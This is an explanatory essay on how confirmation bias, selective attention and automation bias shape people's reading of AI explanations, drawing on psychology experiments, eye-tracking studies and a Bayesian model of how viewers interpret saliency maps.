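# Confirmation Bias and Selective Attention in How People Read AI Explanations

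## AI explanations, prior beliefs and what counts as confirmation bias

AI explanations are outputs meant to show how or why an AI model behaves as it does. They can be images, scores, tables or text, and most people who see them have no other way to look inside the model. A prior belief is whatever a person thought before seeing the explanation, for example about whether AI deserves trust, what the right answer is, or what nurses or job applicants are like. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour a prior belief. Psychologists had studied this bias for decades before anyone tried to explain an AI model to the public, and research on AI explanations borrows most of its concepts from them.

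### Kinds of explanation

When a model makes a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a saliency map can show which parts of the image most influenced the output by marking them with an overlay, often in red and yellow. The highlighted area might be the lower left lung or a hospital's label in the corner of the film.

Feature attribution does a similar job with numbers, scoring each input feature by how much it raised or lowered a prediction. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of repaying and gives one applicant 62%. The attribution might give her income a score of plus 20 points and her two missed payments minus 8. SHAP, a widely used method, produces scores of this kind, which add up to the difference between her prediction and the average. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model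 to the results. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?*, a typology drawn from the research literature, that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and can disagree even when neither is wrong. Anyone with access to both can therefore choose the explanation they like better.

The other common forms of explanation are simpler. A composite portrait is one face made by aligning and blending many generated faces. For example, blending 200 generated pictures of "a nurse" might produce a young woman with light skin. A summary table shows a model's outputs by group, such as a hiring model shortlisting 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. Written reasoning is the model's own explanation in words, as when a chatbot suggests indigestion "because the pain began right after a large meal".

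People often cite portraits and tables as evidence of AI bias, meaning a systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts groups of people. One picture of a male surgeon is not enough to establish such a difference, though a pattern across hundreds of pictures might be. Two people can read a table the same way and still disagree about whether the difference is unfair.

An explanation can be plausible (convincing to a person) without being faithful (accurate about what the model does). On the X-ray, a bright patch over the lung looks sensible, while one over the hospital's label looks like a glitch. But if the model relied on the label, the odd-looking map is the faithful one, and a viewer who ignores it dismisses useful evidence. Bove and colleagues similarly note that explanations that contradict what experts know can lead people to doubt a correct prediction, but can also help them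 find a fault in the system.

### The parts of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) reviewed the psychological experiments up to that time. He used the term only for selectivity that people are not aware of. Unlike a defence lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, a person with confirmation bias builds one while believing that they are weighing the evidence. The bias can occur at several stages, from looking for evidence to remembering it.

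Confirmation bias can enter first in the search for evidence. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the real rule was "any increasing numbers", every triplet they tried fit it, so their tests couldn't show that the guess was wrong. Similarly, someone who suspects that an image generator draws women for low-paid jobs, and who tries only low-paid jobs, won't discover that it draws women for every job.

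Selective attention means noticing some parts of a display and overlooking others. Nickerson's example is hypochondria. The body constantly produces minor signals that people normally ignore, but a person who suspects an illness starts to notice the ones that fit that illness.

Interpretation matters most when the material is unclear. In 1964 Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people a badly blurred picture and sharpened it step by step. People who had formed a guess from the blur held on to it even when the picture was clear enough for people who first saw it at that point to name it correctly. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman paired drawings of human figures with unrelated statements about the people who had drawn them. Participants reported the relationships they had expected. Neither experiment involved AI, but a composite portrait is also a blurred picture, and a display of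 faces with captions resembles the Chapmans' materials.

Weighting is deciding how much a piece of evidence counts after seeing and understanding it. Nickerson cites work suggesting that people need less evidence to accept a hypothesis they hold than to reject it. He also cites experiments in which participants drew coloured beads from a bag and grew more confident in their guess about its contents, even when the colour they drew was equally likely whether the guess was right or wrong.

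Memory can then reduce any remaining mismatch between a person's theory and the evidence. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked participants to recall their theories and the evidence they had seen, they tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered their own theory.

### When a prior belief is not an error

Many prior beliefs about AI have some basis, and a viewer who dropped them all on seeing a single chart would be reasoning badly. Bayes's rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, gives how much the belief should change. It multiplies the odds a person gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

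Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different beliefs. Suppose an auditor's table shows a gap between men and women, and a gap this large turns up for 60% of biased models and, by chance, for 20% of unbiased ones. One viewer starts out thinking that 20 in every 100 such models are biased. Of those 20, 12 would show the gap, as would 16 of the other 80. So 12 of the 28 models with a gap are biased, and this viewer should now put the probability of bias at 43%. A second viewer starts at 80 in 100. By the same count, 48 biased models and 4 unbiased ones would show the gap, so this viewer should say 92%. The two end up 49 points apart, even though both updated correctly. The gap is three times as likely if the model is biased, so each viewer's odds of bias tripled, from 1:4 to 3:4 for the first and from 4:1 to 12:1 for the second.

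Now suppose a further table points the other way with equal strength, so that it is three times likelier if the model is unbiased. The two tables cancel out. A viewer who counts evidence only when it agrees with them does not end up where they started:

| Viewer | At the start | After the table with a gap | After the table without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts the model is biased, counts both tables | 20% | 43% | 20% |
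| Doubts it, counts only agreeing evidence | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Thinks it is biased, counts both tables | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Thinks so, counts only agreeing evidence | 80% | 92% | 92% |

After three such pairs, the selective doubter's belief is below 1% and the selective believer's is above 99%, even though the evidence is neutral overall. In the milder and more common version, which psychologists call asymmetric updating, a person changes a belief more in response to agreeing evidence than to equally strong disagreeing evidence.

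A subtler mistake by this benchmark is to consider only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis, and not how well it fits the alternative. Nickerson describes many experiments in which people did this. In the example, a reader would be making this mistake if they relied on the 60% figure without considering that unbiased models also produce such a gap 20% of the time. If unbiased models produced it 60% of the time too, the table would be worthless as evidence, however much it looked like what a biased model would produce. One way to find the rate for unbiased models is to use control displays, which have the same form but are made from models without the bias in question.

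People with different prior beliefs can also disagree about the quality of the same evidence without either making an error. Suppose both viewers think it equally likely that the auditor was careful, in which case the figures above hold, or careless, in which case a gap appears 40% of the time whatever the model is like. On seeing the gap, the doubter should lower the chance that the auditor was careful from 50% to 41%, because on the doubter's beliefs a careful auditor would probably have found nothing. The believer should raise it to 57%. Both should still move towards the evidence, the doubter from 20% to 29% and the believer from 80% to 87%. A difference in how people rate evidence is therefore only a weak sign of bias on its own.

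### The capital punishment experiment

This affects how to read the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one reporting that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One of the two compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. Students saw a card with only the result, then the method, criticisms and rebuttals, and gave ratings on scales from −8 to 8.

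Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 for how well it was carried out and the opposing study −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave the study that favoured deterrence a much lower score (−2.1, compared with −0.3). After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less favourable, so the evidence had apparently made the two groups' views more opposed.

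Right after reading the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction the evidence pointed. The pro-deterrence result shifted supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points toward favoring the death penalty. But after reading the study's details and criticisms, opponents reported that it had left them 0.9 points more opposed. Perhaps they found something to dispute in the methodological details.

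Later researchers found problems with the conclusion that people had polarized. It relied on students' own reports of how their minds had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization in reported change, but it did not appear in replications that compared positions before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens, but infrequently. They distinguished it from cases where people who began neutral arrived at a moderate position.

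The other problem is that every student received the same mixed evidence, so the experiment had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran it online with the original wording and got very similar results from the 118 people who saw mixed evidence. Supporters and opponents again rated the studies in opposite ways and said their views had moved further apart. But these 118 were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned 686 participants (the count given in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which changes no conclusions) to read two favourable reports, two unfavourable ones or some other pair. Reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike.

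In these data each side's belief in deterrence responded, if anything, more to evidence against its own view than to evidence for it. This is the reverse of asymmetric updating, though people who start near the end of a scale have little room to move further in that direction. Guess and Coppock also caution that averages cannot rule out a few individuals who became more convinced of their original view. They note that Bayesian reasoning can produce polarization if people disagree about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Other research agrees with their main point. *Confronting Core Issues*, a paper on attitude polarization, summarises recent studies in which people who received factual corrections generally moved towards the evidence.

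Of the two parts of the 1979 result, only the skewed rating of evidence holds up, and the auditor example shows that people who reason correctly can produce a similar skew. To distinguish bias from sound reasoning, researchers need to measure how much each person's belief changed and estimate how much it should have changed.

### Proposed causes

The most familiar explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions they want to reach. Nickerson relies on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in 1990 that motivation works through ordinary thinking. People who want a conclusion search their memory in a biased way, so facts and rules that support it come to mind more easily. But the conclusion still has to look justified to them, which limits how much their wishes can influence what they conclude.

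Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up AI predictions about their future as investors and randomly chose who received flattering ones. People rated the flattering predictions as more valid, reliable and personal than the unflattering ones. This fits motivated reasoning, but many people also expect to do well, and for them good news agrees with a prior belief. The effects of wishes and expectations are therefore hard to separate in experiments of this kind.

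Wishes cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears when people have no stake in the answer, as in Wason's experiment, where no one cared about even numbers. Several psychologists therefore attribute the bias to limits on thinking. Michael Doherty and Clifford Mynatt proposed that people can consider only one hypothesis at a time. They told participants how often patients with disease A have a certain symptom, then let them choose one more fact. Most asked about another symptom of disease A, although the useful question was how often the first symptom occurs with disease B. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that people habitually test cases where they expect a "yes". This shortcut is sensible in many situations but fails in some, including Wason's experiment.

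The evidence is mixed on which cause dominates. The psychologist Jonathan Evans noted that telling participants to look for disconfirming cases usually did not improve their performance, which suggests that they could not think of any. David Perkins and colleagues, however, found that people could produce arguments against their own position when asked but did not volunteer them. Nickerson thinks both kinds of cause operate and reinforce each other. He adds that some apparent bias may be prudence, since people often care more about avoiding a serious mistake than about finding the truth. A job applicant who reads a hiring model's summary table may reasonably consider it worse to miss a bias in the model than to suspect one that isn't there.

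### Beliefs about AI, the task and the people shown

Three different kinds of prior belief can colour the reading of an AI explanation, and experiments often measure only one of them.

Some prior beliefs are about AI itself, for instance that algorithms are neutral or that companies build them carelessly. In Lee's experiment, participants received fictitious predictions attributed to AI, astrology and a personality test. People with more positive attitudes to AI found the AI predictions more credible, and so did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. A reflective thinking style made no significant difference. These are correlations, so they do not show that changing someone's attitude to AI would change how they read its output.

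Other prior beliefs concern the task, such as which diagnosis is right or which applicant should get the loan. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, created such beliefs during the experiment. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a recommendation, presented as coming from an AI system, with two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers had scripted the reasons, so the experiment tests listeners rather than a model. Beliefs about the task can also lead to belief projection, in which people assume the model will decide as they would.

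The remaining kind of prior belief is about the people shown. Nickerson describes a 1983 experiment in which John Darley and Paget Gross showed all participants the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed the child came from a well-off family rated her ability above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor family rated it below.

A viewer judging a composite portrait of "a nurse" can draw on all of these prior beliefs at once, and they may conflict. The viewer may distrust AI companies and so expect a stereotype, yet also think that a young woman's face fairly represents nurses. If that viewer calls the portrait unbiased, a researcher who asked only about attitudes to AI will record the viewer as having gone against their prior belief.

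### Trusting an answer because a machine gave it

Confirmation bias also differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. The two look identical when the recommendation matches what a person already believes, because both lead the person to accept it. When the recommendation contradicts that belief, automation bias leads the person to adopt the recommendation, while confirmation bias leads them to keep their original view.

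Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had the recommendation agree with each participant's first diagnosis in half of the cases and contradict it in the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of the cases with agreement and 45.7% of those with contradiction. The second figure looks much more like deference to the supposed AI than like stubbornness. The researchers base their case for confirmation bias on participants' confidence, which rose by 0.96 on a seven-point scale after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They argue that pure deference would have moved confidence by similar amounts in both directions.

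That inference is shaky because the 0.09 is an average across people who kept their diagnosis and became less sure of it (by 0.36) and people who switched and were then rating a different diagnosis. The researchers found the same imbalance when they repeated the analysis on cases where participants kept their original choice. But that analysis leaves out the people most affected by contradiction, because they had switched. A better test would ask participants for the probability of each of the three diagnoses before and after the recommendation, and compare the changes with what Bayes's rule prescribes given how accurate they believed the system to be.

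## What viewers notice in an explanation and what they overlook

People can weigh only the evidence they notice, and some evidence is lost before they see the explanation. *GLEaN* (2026), which presents a method for making composite portraits, notes that blending keeps the average face and discards the variation around it, so very different sets of faces can produce similar portraits. Viewers then look at part of what is displayed, notice part of what they look at, and later remember part of what they noticed.

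People can miss even a large, visible object when they are looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of these experts missed it even though they were examining the scan closely.

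### How researchers measure attention

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while prescribing drugs for a mannequin. A screen showed a dose recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, next to four kinds of explanation. The doctors' gaze rested on the screen 962 times on average when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors gave the explanations similar attention in both cases, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

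Gaze doesn't reveal what a person is thinking. The doctors gave the explanation that showed training examples low ratings for usefulness, yet they looked at it more, relative to its size, than at the other three. They may have found it interesting or struggled to understand it.

Viewing time is easier to collect but less precise. In the 2023 mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, participants opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at a panel of "case attributions" for more than two seconds in only 9%. Times that short are good evidence that people did not read something, but long times are weaker evidence that they did, because a panel can stay open while the viewer looks elsewhere.

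The remaining methods rely on what people say. An open question such as "what did you notice?" doesn't suggest an answer, but people leave out whatever seems unimportant or impolite. Recall tests measure what people remember, but they can't distinguish what someone never saw from what they forgot. Memory also shifts to fit a person's theory, as Kuhn's participants showed.

### Political views and a climate graph

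One of the more direct tests of whether beliefs affect where people look did not involve AI. Luo and Zhao (2019), in *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action*, showed 207 students at a Canadian university a graph of global temperature change from 1880 to 2013. They told half of the students what the line showed and the other half only that it showed some value. The second group was a control, because politics should not affect how people look at an unnamed quantity. The researchers used an eye tracker to compare the time each student spent looking at the steep stretch after 1990 with the time spent on the flat stretch from 1940 to 1980. The students then estimated the average change and rated their own politics from very liberal to very conservative.

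The second experiment showed 177 Americans a similar graph online. A black mask covered the graph except for a small window around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's position approximated where they were looking. The table gives the correlations from both experiments, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Relationship | Exp. 1, temperature | Exp. 1, unnamed value | Exp. 2, temperature | Exp. 2, unnamed value |
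| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More conservative politics and more attention to the rise | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| More attention to the rise and a higher estimate | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.10 |

The top row shows whether politics affected where people looked, and none of its figures differs reliably from zero. Luo and Zhao still interpret the −0.15 as a sign that liberals tended to look more at the rise. The second experiment's result is slightly in the opposite direction, and pooling the two temperature groups gives about −0.05. Luo and Zhao suggest that a small bump around 1945 in the second graph made the two stretches too similar to reveal a bias. That could be right, and samples of this size can't rule out a small effect, but the experiments don't show that liberals and conservatives looked at different parts of the graph.

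The finding in the bottom row has stronger support. People who looked longer at the rise gave higher estimates, but only when they knew that the line showed temperature. The control groups didn't show this pattern, so looking at a steep line isn't enough to raise an estimate. People who already expected strong warming may have both looked for the rise and given a high figure. Luo and Zhao couldn't check this because they recorded people's politics but not their beliefs about the climate.

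In a third experiment, with 278 Americans, Luo and Zhao coloured part of the line red. Making the rising stretch red increased its share of attention from 24.6% to 28.6%, so colour shifted attention, which politics had not measurably done. They also asked participants to sign a climate petition. Among liberals, 57% agreed when the rise was red and 45% when the flat stretch was red. Among conservatives, 19% (5 of 26) agreed when the rise was red and 32% (8 of 25) when the flat stretch was red. Luo and Zhao conclude that highlighting the stronger evidence discouraged conservatives, but these groups are too small to support that claim.

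The evidence is better that concern draws people to a topic. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a 2025 review, describes eye-tracking research in which people who were very concerned about the climate attended to climate-related words ahead of neutral ones. Noticing a topic is different from favouring one side of the evidence about it. Someone who worries about racism in AI might be quicker to notice race in a set of faces, whether or not the set is biased.

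### Race and emotion in training images

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 769 participants, who saw a prototype of a system that recognises emotions from faces, along with images used to train it. In some versions the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones Black, so a model trained on them could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally.

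Most participants reported no bias. They judged bias by the system's performance, and perceived it when the system classified white people's emotions correctly and Black people's wrongly. Sundar, quoted in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

The third experiment best shows who notices bias. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of images. One set paired happy white faces with unhappy Black ones, another reversed the pairing, a third showed only white people, a fourth showed only Black people, and the last, a control, had no link between race and emotion. Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias, and often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

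The reversed set contained an equally strong link between race and emotion, so general alertness to such patterns cannot explain this result. Black participants may have expected AI systems to treat Black people unfairly. They may also have paid more attention to an unflattering picture of their own group, as most people would. Chen and colleagues compared groups of people rather than beliefs, so their results fit both explanations.

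It is also unclear what the majority missed. A participant could have noticed that every happy face was white but still answered that the system was fair because they didn't know this matters for a trained model. That would be a gap in knowledge about machine learning rather than a failure of attention. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking people to describe the two sets of faces before mentioning race or fairness.

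### Errors that museum visitors excused

People who notice an error don't always count it against the system. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (Meyer, Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested an app at the National Gallery of Denmark in August 2023. Visitors used it to browse the museum's paintings by the objects in them, based on about 109,000 labels from an object-detection model. Some labels were plainly wrong. The model had labelled a spear as a flute and a surgical operation as a guitar, partly because it had only 120 different labels to choose from and none covered surgery.

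Of the 22 visitors who tried the app, 12 said in interviews that they had noticed wrong labels, and none of the 12 said it bothered them. Several made excuses for the model. One pointed out that the supposed flutes were all "long, thin objects", and others wondered whether they were mistaken themselves. One visitor, though, became suspicious after starting to doubt that an object labelled as a skull was a skull.

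The other ten visitors are harder to interpret. Meyer and colleagues write that questionable labels were easy to find in most categories, but visitors chose their own route through the app and spent a median of eight minutes on it, so some may have seen few errors. The researchers also suggest that visitors dismissed unclear images as noise and concentrated on the sharper ones. Visitors could also have been lenient because they trusted the museum or believed that art has no single correct reading. Without a comparison group that saw correct labels, the researchers couldn't measure how often people report errors that aren't there.

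Meyer and colleagues compare their visitors with those in an earlier experiment at the Munch Museum in Norway. In *Sensitive Pictures*, Benford, Løvlie and colleagues (2022) filmed visitors' faces while a recorded voice, speaking as the painter Edvard Munch, asked about their experience. Software estimated their enjoyment, engagement and frustration from facial movements. Each visitor then received a postcard with these estimates and their own earlier ratings. Of the 39 people interviewed, 11 said the postcard matched what they had felt, 19 partly agreed, 2 were sceptical, and the researchers had no answer from the other 7.

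Some visitors described the experience warmly and then read that they had been "very frustrated". Several looked for a reason. One suggested back pain, another had needed the toilet, and a third decided the exhibition had been smaller than she expected.

This resembles Nickerson's example of hypochondria, but these visitors had not thought of themselves as frustrated until the software suggested it. They were giving up a prior belief rather than protecting one, which is closer to automation bias. Benford and colleagues suggest that politeness towards the interviewer and the scientific look of the postcard may have contributed. The visitors may even have been right that they were frustrated, since people can overlook their own discomfort and the researchers had no independent measure of it.

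### How closely people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found out almost by accident how little of an explanation people read. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw feature attributions, shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

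To identify careless participants, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% figure probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The instruction appeared only with the easiest student in the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and participants had little reason to read on. Anyone who read the instruction but took it for a glitch would also have failed. The fast participants were not careless about the task. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the harder students.

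More relevant to confirmation bias, participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. The doctors in the intensive-care simulation likewise looked more at unsafe advice, which presumably clashed with their own judgement. In both cases, people gave more attention to what they disagreed with, which is the opposite of what we would expect if biased viewers look away from unwelcome evidence.

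Scrutinising only what one disagrees with can still protect a belief, as it may have done in the capital punishment experiment. For example, if a hiring model recommends the applicant a manager already prefers, the manager may skip the explanation, which would have shown that the model relied on the applicant's postcode.

The halved time is weaker evidence about reading than it looks. Spillner and colleagues found the same pattern among people who saw no explanation, so participants must have spent part of the extra time after a disagreement reconsidering their decision. The researchers also did not control when the AI agreed. It would naturally have agreed more often on easy cases, although they adjusted for differences between students and for how long the first choice took. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues avoided this problem by scripting when the AI agreed, but their argument did not depend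 on what people read.

Format affected how long participants took even more than agreement did. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text, although all three gave the same information. Much of the extra time with text is the time it takes to read a paragraph, so viewing times are weak evidence of which format people study more carefully. The same problem affects comparisons of viewing times for composite portraits and tables.

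### Layout, effort and unfamiliarity

Highlighting is one of several ordinary causes that can make people overlook evidence, whatever they believe. In the 2023 experiment *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, people inspected moulds for faults with help from an AI system. When the system reported a fault that didn't exist, participants searched the rest of the mould for 2.1 seconds if the system had highlighted a spot, and for 3.9 seconds if it hadn't. They had no obvious reason to prefer one part of a mould over another, so the highlight itself must have narrowed their search.

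Other designs lead people to look back at the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, showed 56 clinically trained people 24 chest X-rays, each with an AI recommendation. Six of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the participants could open a card listing which region and features to check. When the recommendation was wrong, this half looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often than the other half. Text can similarly direct attention within a chart.

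The effort of reading an explanation matters most when the explanation is written reasoning. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants said they look for errors in a model's reasoning by checking the initial plan, some go to the key assumptions or results, and some look for passages where the model repeats itself. Many found the reasoning too long to follow. Two people with the same prior beliefs could therefore take different evidence from the same text.

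Unfamiliar notation confuses even experts in the subject. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts with prediction intervals, which mark the range where the true value should fall 95% of the time. Participants often misread the intervals. A planner can make this mistake without wanting the forecast to be right or wrong.

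### Separating the reader's opinion from the display

Researchers have to rule out these other causes before they can attribute a misreading to belief. Luo and Zhao did so by keeping the graph the same and changing only its topic, and Chen and colleagues did so in part by reversing the pairing of race and emotion. The museum studies had no such comparison. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the effects of layout and of the reader's opinion in the same experiment.

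Researchers showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each, mostly short reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers believed that darker shading marked words that mattered more to a model judging whether a review was positive or negative, but the researchers had assigned the shading at random. For each sentence, workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word was to the model. A perfect reader would have relied on the shading alone. Because the shading was random, any consistent effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader or the layout.

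Shading had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the map as intended. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings as the session went on, and none of these effects depends on what people believe about reviews or AI.

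Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, again found effects of word length and session order, this time with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia, using both random shading and real SHAP scores. The shading of adjacent words also had an effect. With random shading, a dark "New" in "New York" could make "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase could make "York" seem less important. Neighbouring words still had an influence with SHAP scores, but the pattern of effects from left and right neighbours changed.

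Workers rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than their shading justified. Schuff and colleagues concluded that people were partly answering the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves. Some workers' comments support this. One couldn't see why a full stop would matter and rated it 3, even though it was shaded red.

The effect of emotional words is some of the clearest evidence that opinions affect how people read an AI explanation, but it is less robust than the evidence on layout. The effect of word length appeared in all three of Schuff and colleagues' experiments, including one in German and one with real attribution scores. The effect of emotional words appeared with random shading but not with real scores, and the researchers did not test it in German. Real scores may be a harder test because a model that judges reviews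 probably does rely on words like "terrible". A reader who rates "terrible" as important could be following their own opinion or reading the shading correctly.

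## How viewers compare an explanation with the one they would give

People sometimes read their own opinions into a saliency map. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) presents a mathematical theory of how they might do so. According to the theory, people start by expecting the model to decide as they would, an expectation called belief projection. They then compare the saliency map with the one they would draw to justify each possible answer. The closer the match, the more they believe the model gave that answer.

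The idea of projection comes from research on how people judge each other. People who know nothing about a stranger's preferences tend to assume the stranger shares their own. They seem to do the same with AI. In the laboratory experiment *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), one group predicted what generative AI would choose and another predicted what other people would choose. Participants' predictions followed their own choices almost as closely for AI as for people. The predictions about people were much more accurate, though, so projection may be a better guide to humans than to AI.

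### The similarity model

Suppose a model has to label a photo as either a toaster or a quill. A viewer sees the photo and a saliency map, but not the label, and has to guess which one the model chose. Yang and colleagues describe the viewer's reasoning with Bayes's rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

Here x is the photo, e is the saliency map (a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel) and c is a label, such as "toaster". The prior, P(c | x), is how likely the viewer thought it was, before seeing the map, that the model chose c. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how well this map fits what the viewer would expect to see if the model had chosen c. The sum Σ adds the same product for both labels, with c′ standing for each in turn, so that the final probabilities total 1. The result, P(c | e, x), is the viewer's belief after seeing the map.

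The psychological part of the theory is the formula for the likelihood:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − s))

Here, s is the similarity between the actual map and the one the viewer would draw for label c, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). The decay rate, λ, is a positive number that sets how heavily a mismatch counts against a label, and exp is the exponential function. The psychologist Roger Shepard had found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less similar, and that the decline is roughly exponential.

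To measure s, the researchers used cosine similarity:

s = Σ (eᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the value of pixel i in the actual map, dᵢ is its value in the viewer's drawing, and each sum runs over all the pixels. Only pixels marked in both the map and the drawing add to the numerator, and the denominator adjusts for how much is marked in each. For example, if a picture had four pixels, the viewer marked the first and second, and the second and third were marked in the map, the similarity would be 1 ÷ (√2 × √2), or 0.5.

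Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that the model chose "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the viewer's drawing for "toaster" and 0.7 to their drawing for "quill", and the decay rate is 5. The likelihood is 5 × exp(−3.5), or 0.15, for "toaster" and 5 × exp(−1.5), or 1.12, for "quill". (These are probability densities, so they can be above 1.) Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for "toaster" and 0.2 × 1.12 = 0.22 for "quill". The viewer's belief in "toaster" therefore falls from 80% to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.22), or about 35%.

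The viewer's confidence depends heavily on the decay rate. The same viewer would still be 73% sure of "toaster" with a rate of 1, but only 7% sure with a rate of 10. If the two similarities were swapped, a viewer with a rate of 5 would go from 80% to 97% sure.

This viewer follows Bayes's rule and can change their mind, so belief projection is not automatically confirmation bias. But the viewer assumes that the model would justify a label as they would, and this can mislead them. Suppose the quill is lying on a kitchen counter, and the model correctly chose "toaster" because it had learned that toasters stand on counters. The map would mark the counter and so look more like the viewer's drawing for "quill", and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the model had made a mistake.

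### How well the theory predicts people's guesses

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photos and ResNet-50, an older image classifier, which had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the model had picked, the true one or a wrong one. A group of 41 saw only the photos, and their answers supplied the priors. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. To estimate the maps that people would draw, the researchers asked 65 others to outline the regions for the true label and 72 to outline those for the wrong one.

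Without maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the model had chosen the true label. Belief projection predicts this, since people find most of these photos easy, but we would also expect it if people simply think AI is accurate. Someone who is sure that a photo shows a toaster, and that image classifiers rarely fail, will guess "toaster" without assuming that the model sees the photo as they do. Questions of taste would test projection better because they have no correct answer.

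The maps raised the share of correct guesses from about 33% to 47% when the model was wrong. When the model was right, the share fell slightly, from about 86% to 83%. The theory predicted a similar pattern. Across the photos, its predictions of how often people would guess the model's label correlated at .86 with how often they did.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the theory starts from the answers of people who saw no map, which already predict much of what people say when they see one. The similarity part of the theory improves the forecast modestly. Based on the figures that Yang and colleagues report, a forecast that ignored the maps would typically miss by about 19 percentage points per photo, and the full theory would miss by about 15. Some of the remaining error must be noise, since each average comes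 from fewer than 50 people.

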